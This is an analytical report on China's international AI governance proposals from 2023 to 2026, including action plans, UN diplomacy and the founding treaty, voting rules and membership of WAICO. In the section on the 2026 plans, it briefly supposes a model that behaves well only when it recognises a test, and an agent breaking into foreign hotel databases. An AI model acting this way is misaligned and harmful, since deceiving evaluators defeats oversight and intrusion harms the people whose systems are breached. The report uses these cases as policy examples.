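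China has proposed binding rules in other fields. The Strategist notes that China and Russia put forward a draft treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, though few countries supported it. In 2023, China offered only principles for AI. A 2026 China Daily article sympathetic to Chinese policy agrees with the critics on this point, describing China's idea of governance as "an enabling framework rather than a restrictive regime".

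Defenders of the initiative have a good argument about representation. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and other developing countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but none was on the next day's list of governments that would work on testing. Huang, who is wary of China's motives, argued that democracies have an obligation to give developing countries a voice. He added that these countries will matter more to safety as AI spreads, and that including them only in forums where China has undue influence would be a mistake.

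Basu found that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing China's wider programme, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards. Their backing for the 2024 resolution fits this finding, since that text combined help with AI and explicit protection of rights.

Under China's proposed rules, more representation would also not give these countries much power over frontier AI. A small state that feared an American or Chinese laboratory might lose control of a model could raise the matter at the UN, but it would have no right to inspect the laboratory. Either great power could also block a new rule by withholding consent.

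## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 and its successors

On 26 July 2025, the opening day of that year's WAIC, China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which offered other governments a list of things to do, whereas the 2023 initiative had offered principles. The Foreign Ministry published the official English text. Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, opened the conference and proposed a new world AI organisation. According to the translated account of his speech in Geopolitechs (2025), he said people should harness and control AI however it develops. China Daily (2025) reported that he also called global AI governance fragmented and wanted countries to agree on a common framework and rules.

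Three days earlier the Trump administration had released its own AI plan, which aimed to sell far more American AI to allies and keep the country's lead over China. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* described China as positioning itself as an alternative to the United States. The contrast suited China, but officials probably did not write the Chinese plan as a reply, since they could hardly have drafted its thirteen points in three days. Geopolitechs pointed out that both plans promote innovation, infrastructure and an open innovation ecosystem. They differ most on who should lead, with the American plan calling for the United States to set global standards and the Chinese plan favouring the UN.

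The conference formally published the plan, and the drafters never explained who "we" referred to in the text. China removed most of the doubt about this four days later by sending the plan to the UN Secretary-General. The UN's Spanish version of the letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), lists it under an agenda item on following up UN economic and social conferences. China had filed the 2023 initiative under five items, including one on the biological weapons convention. The narrower filing suggests that Chinese diplomats saw the new plan mainly as a development document.

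### What the thirteen points cover

The official English text has about 1,590 words. The shares below are approximate.

| Subject (points) | Main proposals | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and use of AI (1, 2, 3, 9) | Spread AI through industry, farming, schools and hospitals, with public services going first; remove technology barriers | 23% |
| Safety (10) | Risk assessment, testing, tiered management, shared information on threats, data security | 10% |
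| Open source (5) | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines for them | 9% |
| UN processes (11) | An early start for a scientific panel and a global dialogue | 8% |
| Capacity building (12) | Joint laboratories, training, infrastructure and datasets for developing countries | 8% |
| Standards (8) | Faster work on technical standards through the existing international bodies | 7% |
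| Exchanges (13) | Regular contact among companies, researchers and regulators | 6% |
| Energy (7) | Common standards for AI's use of energy and water; low-power chips | 6% |
| Data (6) | Lawful flows of data across borders, perhaps through a global sharing platform; privacy | 6% |
| Infrastructure (4) | Clean power, networks, data centres and common standards for computing power | 5% |
| Preamble | Aims and principles | 11% |

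Safety is the longest single point in the plan, but the passages promoting the development and use of AI are more than twice as long in total. Nearly a fifth of the safety point concerns data security and personal information, which Chinese law already covered in detail.

The drafters limited the open-source point to an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology (非敏感技术资源), which left China free to withhold whatever it considered sensitive. The commerce and science ministries tried to define what counts as sensitive in the export control list they proposed in October 2026.

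### The safety point, word by word

The official English text of the safety point calls for "timely risk assessment of AI" and targeted measures to prevent and respond to risks, leading to a "widely recognized safety governance framework". Countries should "explore categorized and tiered management approaches", which means regulating risky systems more strictly than harmless ones, and "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI". The rest covers data security, research spending, more transparent AI, ways to trace how people use AI services, and platforms for sharing good practice.

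The passage on threats is clearer in Chinese than in English. The English version refers loosely to sharing information and responding to "AI safety risks and threats", while the Chinese text carried by the news site Huanqiu calls for mechanisms for 威胁信息共享 (sharing threat information) and 应急处置 (emergency response). Under such a mechanism, a laboratory that found a way to strip the safeguards from popular models might warn its foreign competitors before criminals found it too. Neither version specifies what counts as a threat, who should report it or who should receive the report.

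The drafters did not say who should do the testing either. The Chinese sentences in this point have no grammatical subject, and the translators supplied "we". Other points do specify who they apply to. Point 9 makes public bodies responsible for regularly assessing the AI they use in services such as health and transport, and point 12 addresses "leading countries in AI". The safety point does not put a similar duty on the companies that build the most capable models.

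The plan has no deadlines and does not rule out any capability or activity. It aims to prevent "misuse and abuse" (误用、滥用) but mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. TC260 covered both seven weeks later in version 2.0 of its safety framework, so the subjects were familiar to Chinese officials.

In Shanghai on the evening of 25 July, Andrew Yao and other scientists released the Shanghai Consensus, a statement that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had helped to prepare. According to Geopolitechs's summary, the Shanghai Consensus called on frontier developers to test their models thoroughly before deployment, have outsiders check them, and tell the government if a model could help non-experts make biochemical weapons. It also called for global red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. Hinton spoke at WAIC the next day about how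 people could survive alongside systems more intelligent than themselves.

Under the official plan, a "risk testing and evaluation system" might one day include the scientists' thresholds, and a framework of rules might include their red lines. But governments could also carry out the plan's entire point on safety by testing only for bias and leaks of personal data.

Under capacity building, the plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country would accept tests done in another. Governments would first have to agree on what a good test is. This makes the idea useful for international control, because foreign inspectors would need a similar agreement before they could judge a laboratory's results. The immediate purpose, though, is to help developing countries. Mutual recognition also lets exporters avoid repeated tests,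 so a Chinese company could test a model once and sell it in several countries.

### What changed from 2023

The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan differ most clearly on safety and sovereignty.

| Clause | Initiative (2023) | Action plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers must ensure that AI always remains under it | No such duty; AI should be "controllable" |
| Risk levels | Countries carry out tiered management | Countries "explore" it |
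| Threats and emergencies | Rapid and effective response | Mechanisms for sharing threat information and for emergency response |
| Criminals and terrorists | Joint action against their misuse of AI | Not mentioned; tracing of AI services to prevent misuse in general |
| Military use | "Prudent" | Not mentioned |
| Sovereignty | A proposal of its own | One of six principles in the preamble, and a phrase in the point on the UN |
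| Foreign suppliers | Must obey local laws and accept local jurisdiction | Not mentioned |
| Political interference through AI | Opposed | Not mentioned |
| Technology controls | Opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |

The safety provisions became more practical in one respect, since officials could set up an exchange of threat information. They also became weaker. The strictest demand of 2023 was to keep AI under human control, but the plan has only the ambiguous adjective 可控 (controllable). In 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to "carry out" tiered management. The 2025 plan calls only for countries to "explore" (探索) it, although China itself had proposed grading AI systems in its first safety framework.

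China also softened its position on sovereignty in the 2025 plan, dropping its most confrontational demands, including those aimed at American companies and chip controls. A government that buys American AI could therefore endorse the plan with less embarrassment than the 2023 initiative.

However, China had not abandoned the 2023 initiative. In November 2025, when asked for its views on science and technology in the age of AI, it sent the initiative, in Chinese, to a UN commission as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). Officials seem to use the initiative for principles and the plan for projects. That explains why the plan contains fewer prohibitions, but it also means that the plan has no project to put the principle of human control into practice. Li affirmed the principle in his speech on the day the plan came out, but none of the plan's thirteen points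 would help a government find out whether a developer was following it.

### AI Plus and the white paper

China's next proposal, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), contained almost nothing about risk. China presented it on 23 September 2025 at a meeting on its Global Development Initiative. The proposal's five "campaigns" cover public services, scientific research, industry, culture and training. "AI Plus" is China's domestic slogan for adding AI to every part of the economy, and the proposal invites other countries to do the same "in light of their national conditions".

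The document's closest reference to safety is a hope that development and "greater security" will reinforce each other. It also predicts that AI will create more jobs. Eight days earlier, TC260 had warned in its framework that AI reduces demand for traditional labour. The two claims are compatible, but China put the warning in a technical document aimed mainly at Chinese readers and the prediction in an appeal to foreign governments.

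The State Council's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), published in June, is the most authoritative of the later texts. White papers explain government policy but create no legal duties. This one promotes the Global Governance Initiative, a general proposal Xi made in 2025 that is easily confused with the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The paper is mainly about the UN and the conduct of a "certain major power", which the government accuses of leaving international organisations and withholding money from them.

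The white paper discusses AI in only a few passages. The government lists it among the fields that urgently need better governance and writes that governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics". The wording resembles that of a 2025 appeal in which, as Xiaomeng Lu recalled in the DigiChina forum, more than 200 AI researchers, former heads of state and others urged the UN to set binding thresholds for AI development. Their red lines were meant to mark things that no developer may do, whereas the government does not specify where its single red line lies.

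Its clearest demand is that all countries ensure "weapon systems remain under human control at all times" and avoid an AI arms race. This is stronger than the 2023 call for "prudent" military use. But it covers only weapons that use AI, so it doesn't address the risk that a civilian laboratory loses control of a model that isn't part of a weapon.

In the same white paper, the government was more specific about climate and nuclear weapons than about AI. It repeated China's target of cutting net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, and its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Outsiders can check whether China meets the emissions target, and would at least know if it broke the nuclear promise. The AI passages contain no comparable commitment about China's own laboratories. This may be partly because climate talks have gone on for decades and produced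 agreed ways to measure emissions, while no such agreement exists for the dangers of an AI model.

At the press conference for the white paper, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, answered a question about global AI governance. He talked about the UN, training for developing countries and open source, and rejected "technological monopolies" (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join the planned organisation.

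### Three plans in one day

On 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's keynote, three parts of the Chinese government presented separate proposals at WAIC. The NDRC and other departments issued the broadest, an action plan. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight actions, on data, computing power, open source, uses of AI, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for good. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", meaning WAICO, although the plan does not name WAICO.

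The promises to developing countries are more concrete than a year earlier. They include affordable computing services and help adapting open-source models to local needs. The document also calls on governments to work together on AI's effects on employment, a subject missing from the 2025 plan.

The safety action is shorter and narrower than its predecessor. In the full Chinese text, published by the financial news service Yicai, countries are to share 网络安全威胁信息, or *cybersecurity* threat information, whereas the 2025 plan did not limit the threats to cybersecurity. Under the 2025 wording, a company that discovered its new model behaved well only when it recognised a test could reasonably have treated this as a threat worth sharing, but now it would first have to argue that a deceptive model is a cybersecurity problem. The new action also omits tiered management and the system for testing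 risks, but it repeats the sentence on open platforms and best practice word for word.

Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes another plan, issued under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which does call for tiered risk prevention and for ethical governance throughout the life of an AI system. Countries would again act according to their national conditions. The NDRC's omission therefore does not show that China had given up tiered management, but the NDRC plan, which reads like WAICO's programme of work, lacks the provisions most useful for controlling frontier AI.

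The CAC's non-binding proposal concerns what the regulator calls the mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability of AI agents, meaning that an agent from one company or country should be able to work with agents from another. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the CAC wants common technical interfaces, shared infrastructure and ways to identify agents, with safeguards for cybersecurity, ethics, human dignity and data. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) adds that safety governance would cover an agent's whole life cycle.

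Identifying agents could matter for safety. If a travel company's agent starts breaking into hotel databases in another country, the victims need to know whose it is before anyone can switch it off. Connecting agents across borders also lets a faulty or hijacked agent reach more systems, so safeguards would have to keep up with the connections.

Samm Sacks of the US think tank New America attended WAIC's smaller sessions on governing agents. She reported in the DigiChina forum that speakers were still asking whether agents should have legal liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory until they are retired. Specialists had not settled who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, which any enforceable rule about agents would need to specify.

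The CAC also included a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, thought such promises would appeal to countries without frontier laboratories, which are most of the world. But she doubted that China would put these promises before its political preferences. For example, she could not imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model from local government data and minority languages, which is meant to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology.

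Chinese scholars have criticised some of this cooperation as well. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai finds that global AI governance has begun to move from principles to mechanisms and projects since China proposed the 2025 plan. It says China is carrying out the plan through open-source models, training, infrastructure and industrial uses. But it argues that cooperation should go beyond selling equipment, providing access to platforms and running short courses, and should not aim to create new technological dependence. The researchers want long-term work on local computing, data governance and tools for evaluating safety, which would let a poor country test a Chinese model itself instead of relying on the supplier's word.

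### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In point 11 of the 2025 plan, China supported two UN mechanisms that governments had agreed to create in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. One is a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI for governments. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss policy. China wanted both to start work early and regarded the UN as the "main channel" (主渠道) for digital governance.

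The official English text calls the first body the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Chinese text carried by Huanqiu calls it 国际人工智能科学小组, which omits "independent", though this could be an ordinary abbreviation. The task China gave both bodies, to "facilitate meaningful discussions", is more revealing. Neither would write rules or inspect laboratories. The panel could still help establish a limit by showing governments that a particular capability is dangerous, so China's support for it matters more than another endorsement of principles.

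The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening session that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially children's safety, according to the Xinhua report *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on the same day about sharing the benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue on* (2026) quotes nothing from him on catastrophic risk. But his theme was "Bridging AI Divides", so the omission is weak evidence of what China wants from the Dialogue as a whole.

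Jia defined digital sovereignty as every country's right to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides". In 2023 sovereignty had mainly meant that foreign suppliers must obey local law. Jia's version is about the customer's freedom to choose a supplier, which in practice protects the freedom to buy from China. He had a reason to stress this, because at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had said that his government wanted the whole world to use American AI, from chips upwards.

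China raised the theme in New York two weeks later, in a paper for a UN meeting on the security of information technology. The Global Times presented the paper as a call for "equal AI sovereignty" in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). At the end of July, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised that China would consult others through the UN on major questions about the future of AI governance, China Daily reported.

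China's preference for the UN serves its interests, because developing countries hold most of the votes there and the United States cannot choose the participants. It also responds to a real problem, since dangerous models could affect countries that were never invited to the meetings of the leading AI powers. But China's support for the UN does not show what it would agree to there.

### Basu's account of a pivot

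Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argued in May 2026 that these documents are part of a larger change in Chinese diplomacy. China used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and the technical standards that came with it. He says it now also wants to rewrite the norms of AI governance and build institutions for it. The exports increase China's material power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach to technology look legitimate.

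Basu drew the comparison from the history of the internet. The United States shaped the early rules in ways that reflected its values and helped its companies, and at first few governments wanted China's system of censorship. Since then many governments, including democratic India and Indonesia, have blocked content or shut down networks. Basu thought they had acted mostly for domestic reasons and had not simply copied China. But their choices made it easier for China to challenge the old liberal norms, and he expected something similar with AI.

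American policy has helped China. Basu noted that the Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and withdrew from international groups that promoted human rights online and helped countries improve their cybersecurity. The diplomatic part of the administration's AI plan was limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Governments looking for training or a seat in discussions therefore had fewer American offers to compare with China's.

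The sequence of texts since 2023 supports the first part of his argument. China moved from principles to projects, then to a programme that seems designed for a permanent organisation, and it took each of its main proposals to the UN. His claim about state control is harder to establish from these texts alone. He describes the UN resolution that China sponsored in 2024 as connecting AI with national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in it, and the 2025 plan uses the word only twice. Jia's speech and the 2023 initiative, which China still submits to UN bodies, are better evidence for his reading.

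Basu also wrote that China increasingly believes it can control the UN. China's support for UN processes is consistent with that belief, but it would also make sense if China merely expected to do better there than in a group led by Washington.

Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk made a more openly competitive argument in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), published the same day. They warned that the country that sets AI standards can strengthen its technological lead and help its companies keep an edge in foreign markets. Their examples included a UN meeting on 5 May, where China's vice minister of science and technology promoted China's part in shaping UN frameworks. They also cited a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted in Washington a week earlier, at which two Chinese experts spoke by video about China's contributions to AI safety.

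This argument explains why China would want to lead the discussion of AI safety even if its leaders worried little about the danger. But leaders who did worry would also send scientists to speak to American legislators, because no limit on frontier AI can work without the United States.

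## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first of China's AI proposals to become a treaty. A state that ratifies the founding agreement takes on legal duties towards the other members, whereas China asked governments only to support its initiatives and action plans. The duties are few and concern money and procedure more than AI.

### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 signatures

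Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Xi promoted it that November at the APEC summit in South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). When officials announced in June 2026 that they were speeding up preparations, CGTN (2026) described the plan as a response to the wish of developing countries, which officials call the Global South, to close the digital divide.

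Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists among them deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian presidential office. Brazil sent its minister for public service management, Esther Dweck, whom Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows at the ceremony. In *WAICO emerges* (2026), András Hárs, a Hungarian lecturer in international law, noted two days after the signing that the agreement was still unpublished.

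Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the others signed through their embassies in Beijing, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which lists Russia as Asian.

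| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
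| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Xinhua (2026), but it did not name the extra state.

### Who stayed out

No G7 or EU member is on the list, and neither are South Korea, Australia or New Zealand. Hárs attributes the American absence to the US government's hostility to AI regulation, and thinks the EU's AI Act is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO.

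India is the most important developing country absent from the list. Hárs attributes its absence to hostility to China over its support for Pakistan, and to Indian interest in the European model of regulation. Pakistan's membership can't be the whole explanation, since India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank alongside both Pakistan and China. In South-East Asia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand are also absent. Hárs found Thailand's absence puzzling because it has very good relations with China. The Thai prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC the day after the ceremony.

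Hárs also found it surprising that only ten African states were among the first signatories, out of the 55 he counts on the continent. He suggested that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice because they owe China for large infrastructure projects. He offered no evidence that China asked for their signatures in return, and a government might sign because membership promises training and costs little. Kenya and Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so joining China's organisation does not mean rejecting Western-led talks.

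SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own. China is the only signatory whose companies build models close to the frontier. A limit on frontier AI that applied only within WAICO would therefore restrain almost only Chinese laboratories, and China would have little reason to accept it while American developers remained unrestricted. That the agreement contains no such limit is weak evidence about what China would accept in a treaty that included the United States.

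### Two states have accepted, and the agreement needs three

WAICO did not yet legally exist when Xi told WAIC on 17 July that it "has come into being", because Article 15 requires three ratifications before the agreement enters into force. The National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision without reservations.

The Foreign Ministry's language in November was more careful than Xi's. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that ratification showed China's commitment to the 筹建进程 (preparatory process) and that China would promote WAICO's 实体化运行 (operation as an actual organisation).

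Russia followed on 18 November, when it published a government resolution accepting the agreement. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the resolution, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). Sputnik (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify the Chinese government, which is usually required before an acceptance takes effect. No third state had announced its ratification by early December, so WAICO did not yet exist as a legal body.

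Calling the 38 signatories "founding members" is premature, because only states that ratify or otherwise accept the agreement will be bound by it and able to vote. China has also not announced who will run the organisation. SESEC reported after the second round of signings that the leadership was still unsettled, and Guo named nobody in November.

### Purposes and functions

Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes, according to a commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. They are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and "non-discriminatory" environment, to make AI more accessible to countries that lack it, and to address "AI risks, challenges and impacts" collectively while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

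Only the fourth purpose concerns danger, and it is broad enough to cover anything from unemployment to loss of control. China's ambassador to the UN also used the word "non-discriminatory" in 2024 when criticizing American technology restrictions.

Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI and lists six functions:

- matching supply and demand among members
- cooperating on capacity building
- aligning and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
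- cooperating on science and technology, and encouraging an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global governance and convergence with UN processes
- cooperating with other international organisations

The matching function would work much like a trade office. If Zambia's health ministry wanted a program to read X-rays, WAICO could put it in touch with a supplier in Shanghai and perhaps with a university that trains technicians. The function on rules and standards is more relevant to safety, and Xi described it in nearly the same words in his keynote.

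WAICO covers only civilian AI, which keeps it out of arguments about weapons, a subject few defence ministries would discuss there. But the same frontier model can have both civilian and military uses. If a company sold a model to hospitals and licensed a copy to an army, WAICO could presumably discuss the hospital version, but the military copy would be outside its mandate despite having the same capabilities.

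SESEC describes three priorities for the organisation's work: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Safety is not among them, but it does appear in China's chair's statement from the July conference, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). China asks leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", put guardrails on their language models and deploy frontier models safely. It also calls for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale" to deal with terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

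The statement describes WAICO's task as bridging the AI divide and helping developing countries to innovate, apply AI and govern it. Chinese officials wrote about frontier risks that week but did not assign work on them to the new body, although an international organisation could do it.

### The Council, the money and the way out

Article 5 creates a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Under Article 6, the Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no description of the chairperson's powers and expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies, which could include a committee on dangerous capabilities, but it is not required to create one.

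According to SESEC, the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The United States could therefore attend without joining, if the Council agreed. SESEC does not mention an observer status for companies, independent scientists or campaign groups. The lack of one would be a handicap for a body dealing with frontier AI, because private companies do most of the development and know the most about their own models.

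Article 9 provides for annual contributions from WAICO's members, on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The postal union has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the poorest countries. WAICO may also take account of a member's ability to pay. Magliveras could not see why the drafters chose the postal union's model. Besides members' contributions, WAICO may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects.

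The Council must approve outside gifts, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. These precautions are probably sufficient for a body that organises training courses. A body that had to decide whether a company's model was too dangerous to release could not safely take that company's money, but the agreement does not seem to provide for such decisions.

Article 10 opens membership to all states. Magliveras noted that it sets no criteria, although the Council must approve applications. A country with frontier laboratories could join without changing its domestic rules. Article 17 lets a member leave with at least a year's written notice, though it must still pay what it owes. If the Council ever adopted a strict rule on training models, a government that disliked it could withdraw and no longer be bound by it after a year.

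### Counting the votes

Article 7 sets the Council's quorum at two-thirds of all members. The Council should decide by consensus, but if this "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough.

With 29 members, at least 20 must attend to meet the two-thirds quorum. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority is 14. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is only 65 per cent of 20. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because "present and voting" usually excludes abstentions, and 13 is just over two-thirds of 19. If five of the 20 abstained, ten votes would be enough.

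| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes that can block if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras worried most that WAICO could begin with only three members. He wrote that the quorum would then be two and that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. He was right about the quorum, but two-thirds of two votes is 1.33, so one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

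His larger point still holds, because two states could run what is meant to be a world organisation. If Kazakhstan became the third member, China and Russia could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions even if Kazakhstan stayed away or voted against them. Russia and Kazakhstan could also outvote China. Later members would have to accept these decisions or find the votes to change them, so interested governments have a reason to ratify soon.

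China has no veto, at least in the rules that Magliveras describes. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it wanted international rules to advance only by consensus. Giving up consensus would be a significant concession if a two-thirds majority could restrict Chinese laboratories, but the Council's functions are mostly to coordinate and assist.

As host and proposer, China will also have influence beyond its vote. It can probably provide the Secretariat with staff, buildings and computing services more easily than any other member, and governments that hope for Chinese technology will hesitate to oppose China openly.

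### Setting, checking and enforcing limits

The Council would come closest to setting a limit through its function of coordinating governance rules and technical standards. It could adopt a common standard under which members expect developers to stop when a model shows a certain capability. It is doubtful that such a decision would bind anyone, because international organisations generally have only the powers their members give them, and "align and coordinate" does not sound like a power to legislate.

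Magliveras mentions no provisions for verification or enforcement, such as inspectors, a duty for members to report on their laboratories or a penalty for ignoring a Council decision. His commentary does not cover every article, but an international power to inspect AI developers would be new, and a lawyer interested in WAICO as a source of binding rules would be very unlikely to omit it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows what an inspecting body needs. Its 1956 statute already provided for safeguards, and most states have since signed agreements that oblige them to declare their nuclear material. Inspectors count the material, take samples and leave cameras and seals behind. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The IAEA also helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming,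 and WAICO resembles the agency in this role. Before WAICO could carry out inspections, its members would have to agree on what inspectors should measure, then amend its agreement or sign a separate one.

A more modest option is for members to restrict access to their own markets. WAICO could develop a shared test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia could each refuse to license models that fail it. China's regulator similarly requires companies to meet standards before launching a chatbot. The importing countries would enforce the rule, so WAICO would not need inspectors. However, the test would come after a model had been trained, and it would not apply to models that laboratories kept for themselves. It would also do little about open-weight models, which people can download without a licence, and WAICO's functions include encouraging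 open source.

### What WAICO is for

Magliveras expects the most from WAICO as a lawmaker. He argues that nothing the UN is doing can lead to legally binding rules ("hard law") on AI, but that WAICO might create them by adopting binding principles and guidelines, without negotiating a new treaty each time. The UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. If the UN asked its scientific panel to draft a legal instrument, he thinks WAICO's work would have to be one of the cornerstones.

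The argument depends on three things that have not happened: the Council gaining the power to bind its members, a two-thirds majority using that power, and the UN giving a panel that assesses evidence the job of drafting law. Magliveras recognises some of the difficulty. He expects several Western states never to join, and adds that private companies develop most AI and that it needs global regulation. He also compares WAICO with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty that, by his account, no state had yet ratified.

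Hárs sees the organisation as the latest example of a pattern in Chinese policy. China works through an existing body if it can gain enough influence there, as with the World Health Organization, and builds a parallel one if Western governments keep control, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. He adds that AI is somewhat different because no global regulator existed for China to rival. SESEC does identify a Western-led counterpart, the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

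*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute on Asia, contains assessments by three experts. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, was the most worried. He thinks WAICO will make China's state-centred approach seem normal, even if it never replaces any existing forum. Organisations that train officials, set technical standards and bring governments together gradually shape what counts as best practice, and members can then argue for the same practices elsewhere. He urged Europeans to watch which countries followed Serbia into the organisation. Georgia had already joined by the time his comments appeared on 4 August.

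The signatories include several governments that restrict political speech, and Hárs noticed that the public statements about WAICO did not cover human rights. But Caster's argument is about what the organisation may do over many years, and he called China's leadership in AI governance more aspiration than reality for now. Brazil, Senegal and South Africa may resist the normalisation of censorship he fears, since democratic governments would have to defend any censorship rules at home.

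Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly groups together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She says that access to technology attracts members, and that Chinese standards would spread more through the infrastructure and models they adopt than through documents. She thinks China may also gain a reliable group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the General Assembly.

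Xi's offers in July support her description. He promised that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and provide a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries. He also promised centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union. China made these promises itself, and Xi did not make them conditional on WAICO membership. The training comes to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but could not by itself give many countries an AI industry.

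Blablová also thought that sudden changes in American policy, such as brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, made China look like the more predictable partner. China weakened that advantage in October when it proposed its own export controls on advanced AI, though these would still let foreigners use Chinese models online.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, connected WAICO with the spread of China's open-weight models. Cheap models that anyone can adapt appeal to poor countries, and each country that adopts them reduces the market for American companies. But she thinks companies that give away their models find it hard to charge for them, so Chinese developers may lack the money to keep competing even if people around the world use their products. If so, they may also resist expensive safety testing unless a regulator or a large customer insists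 on it.

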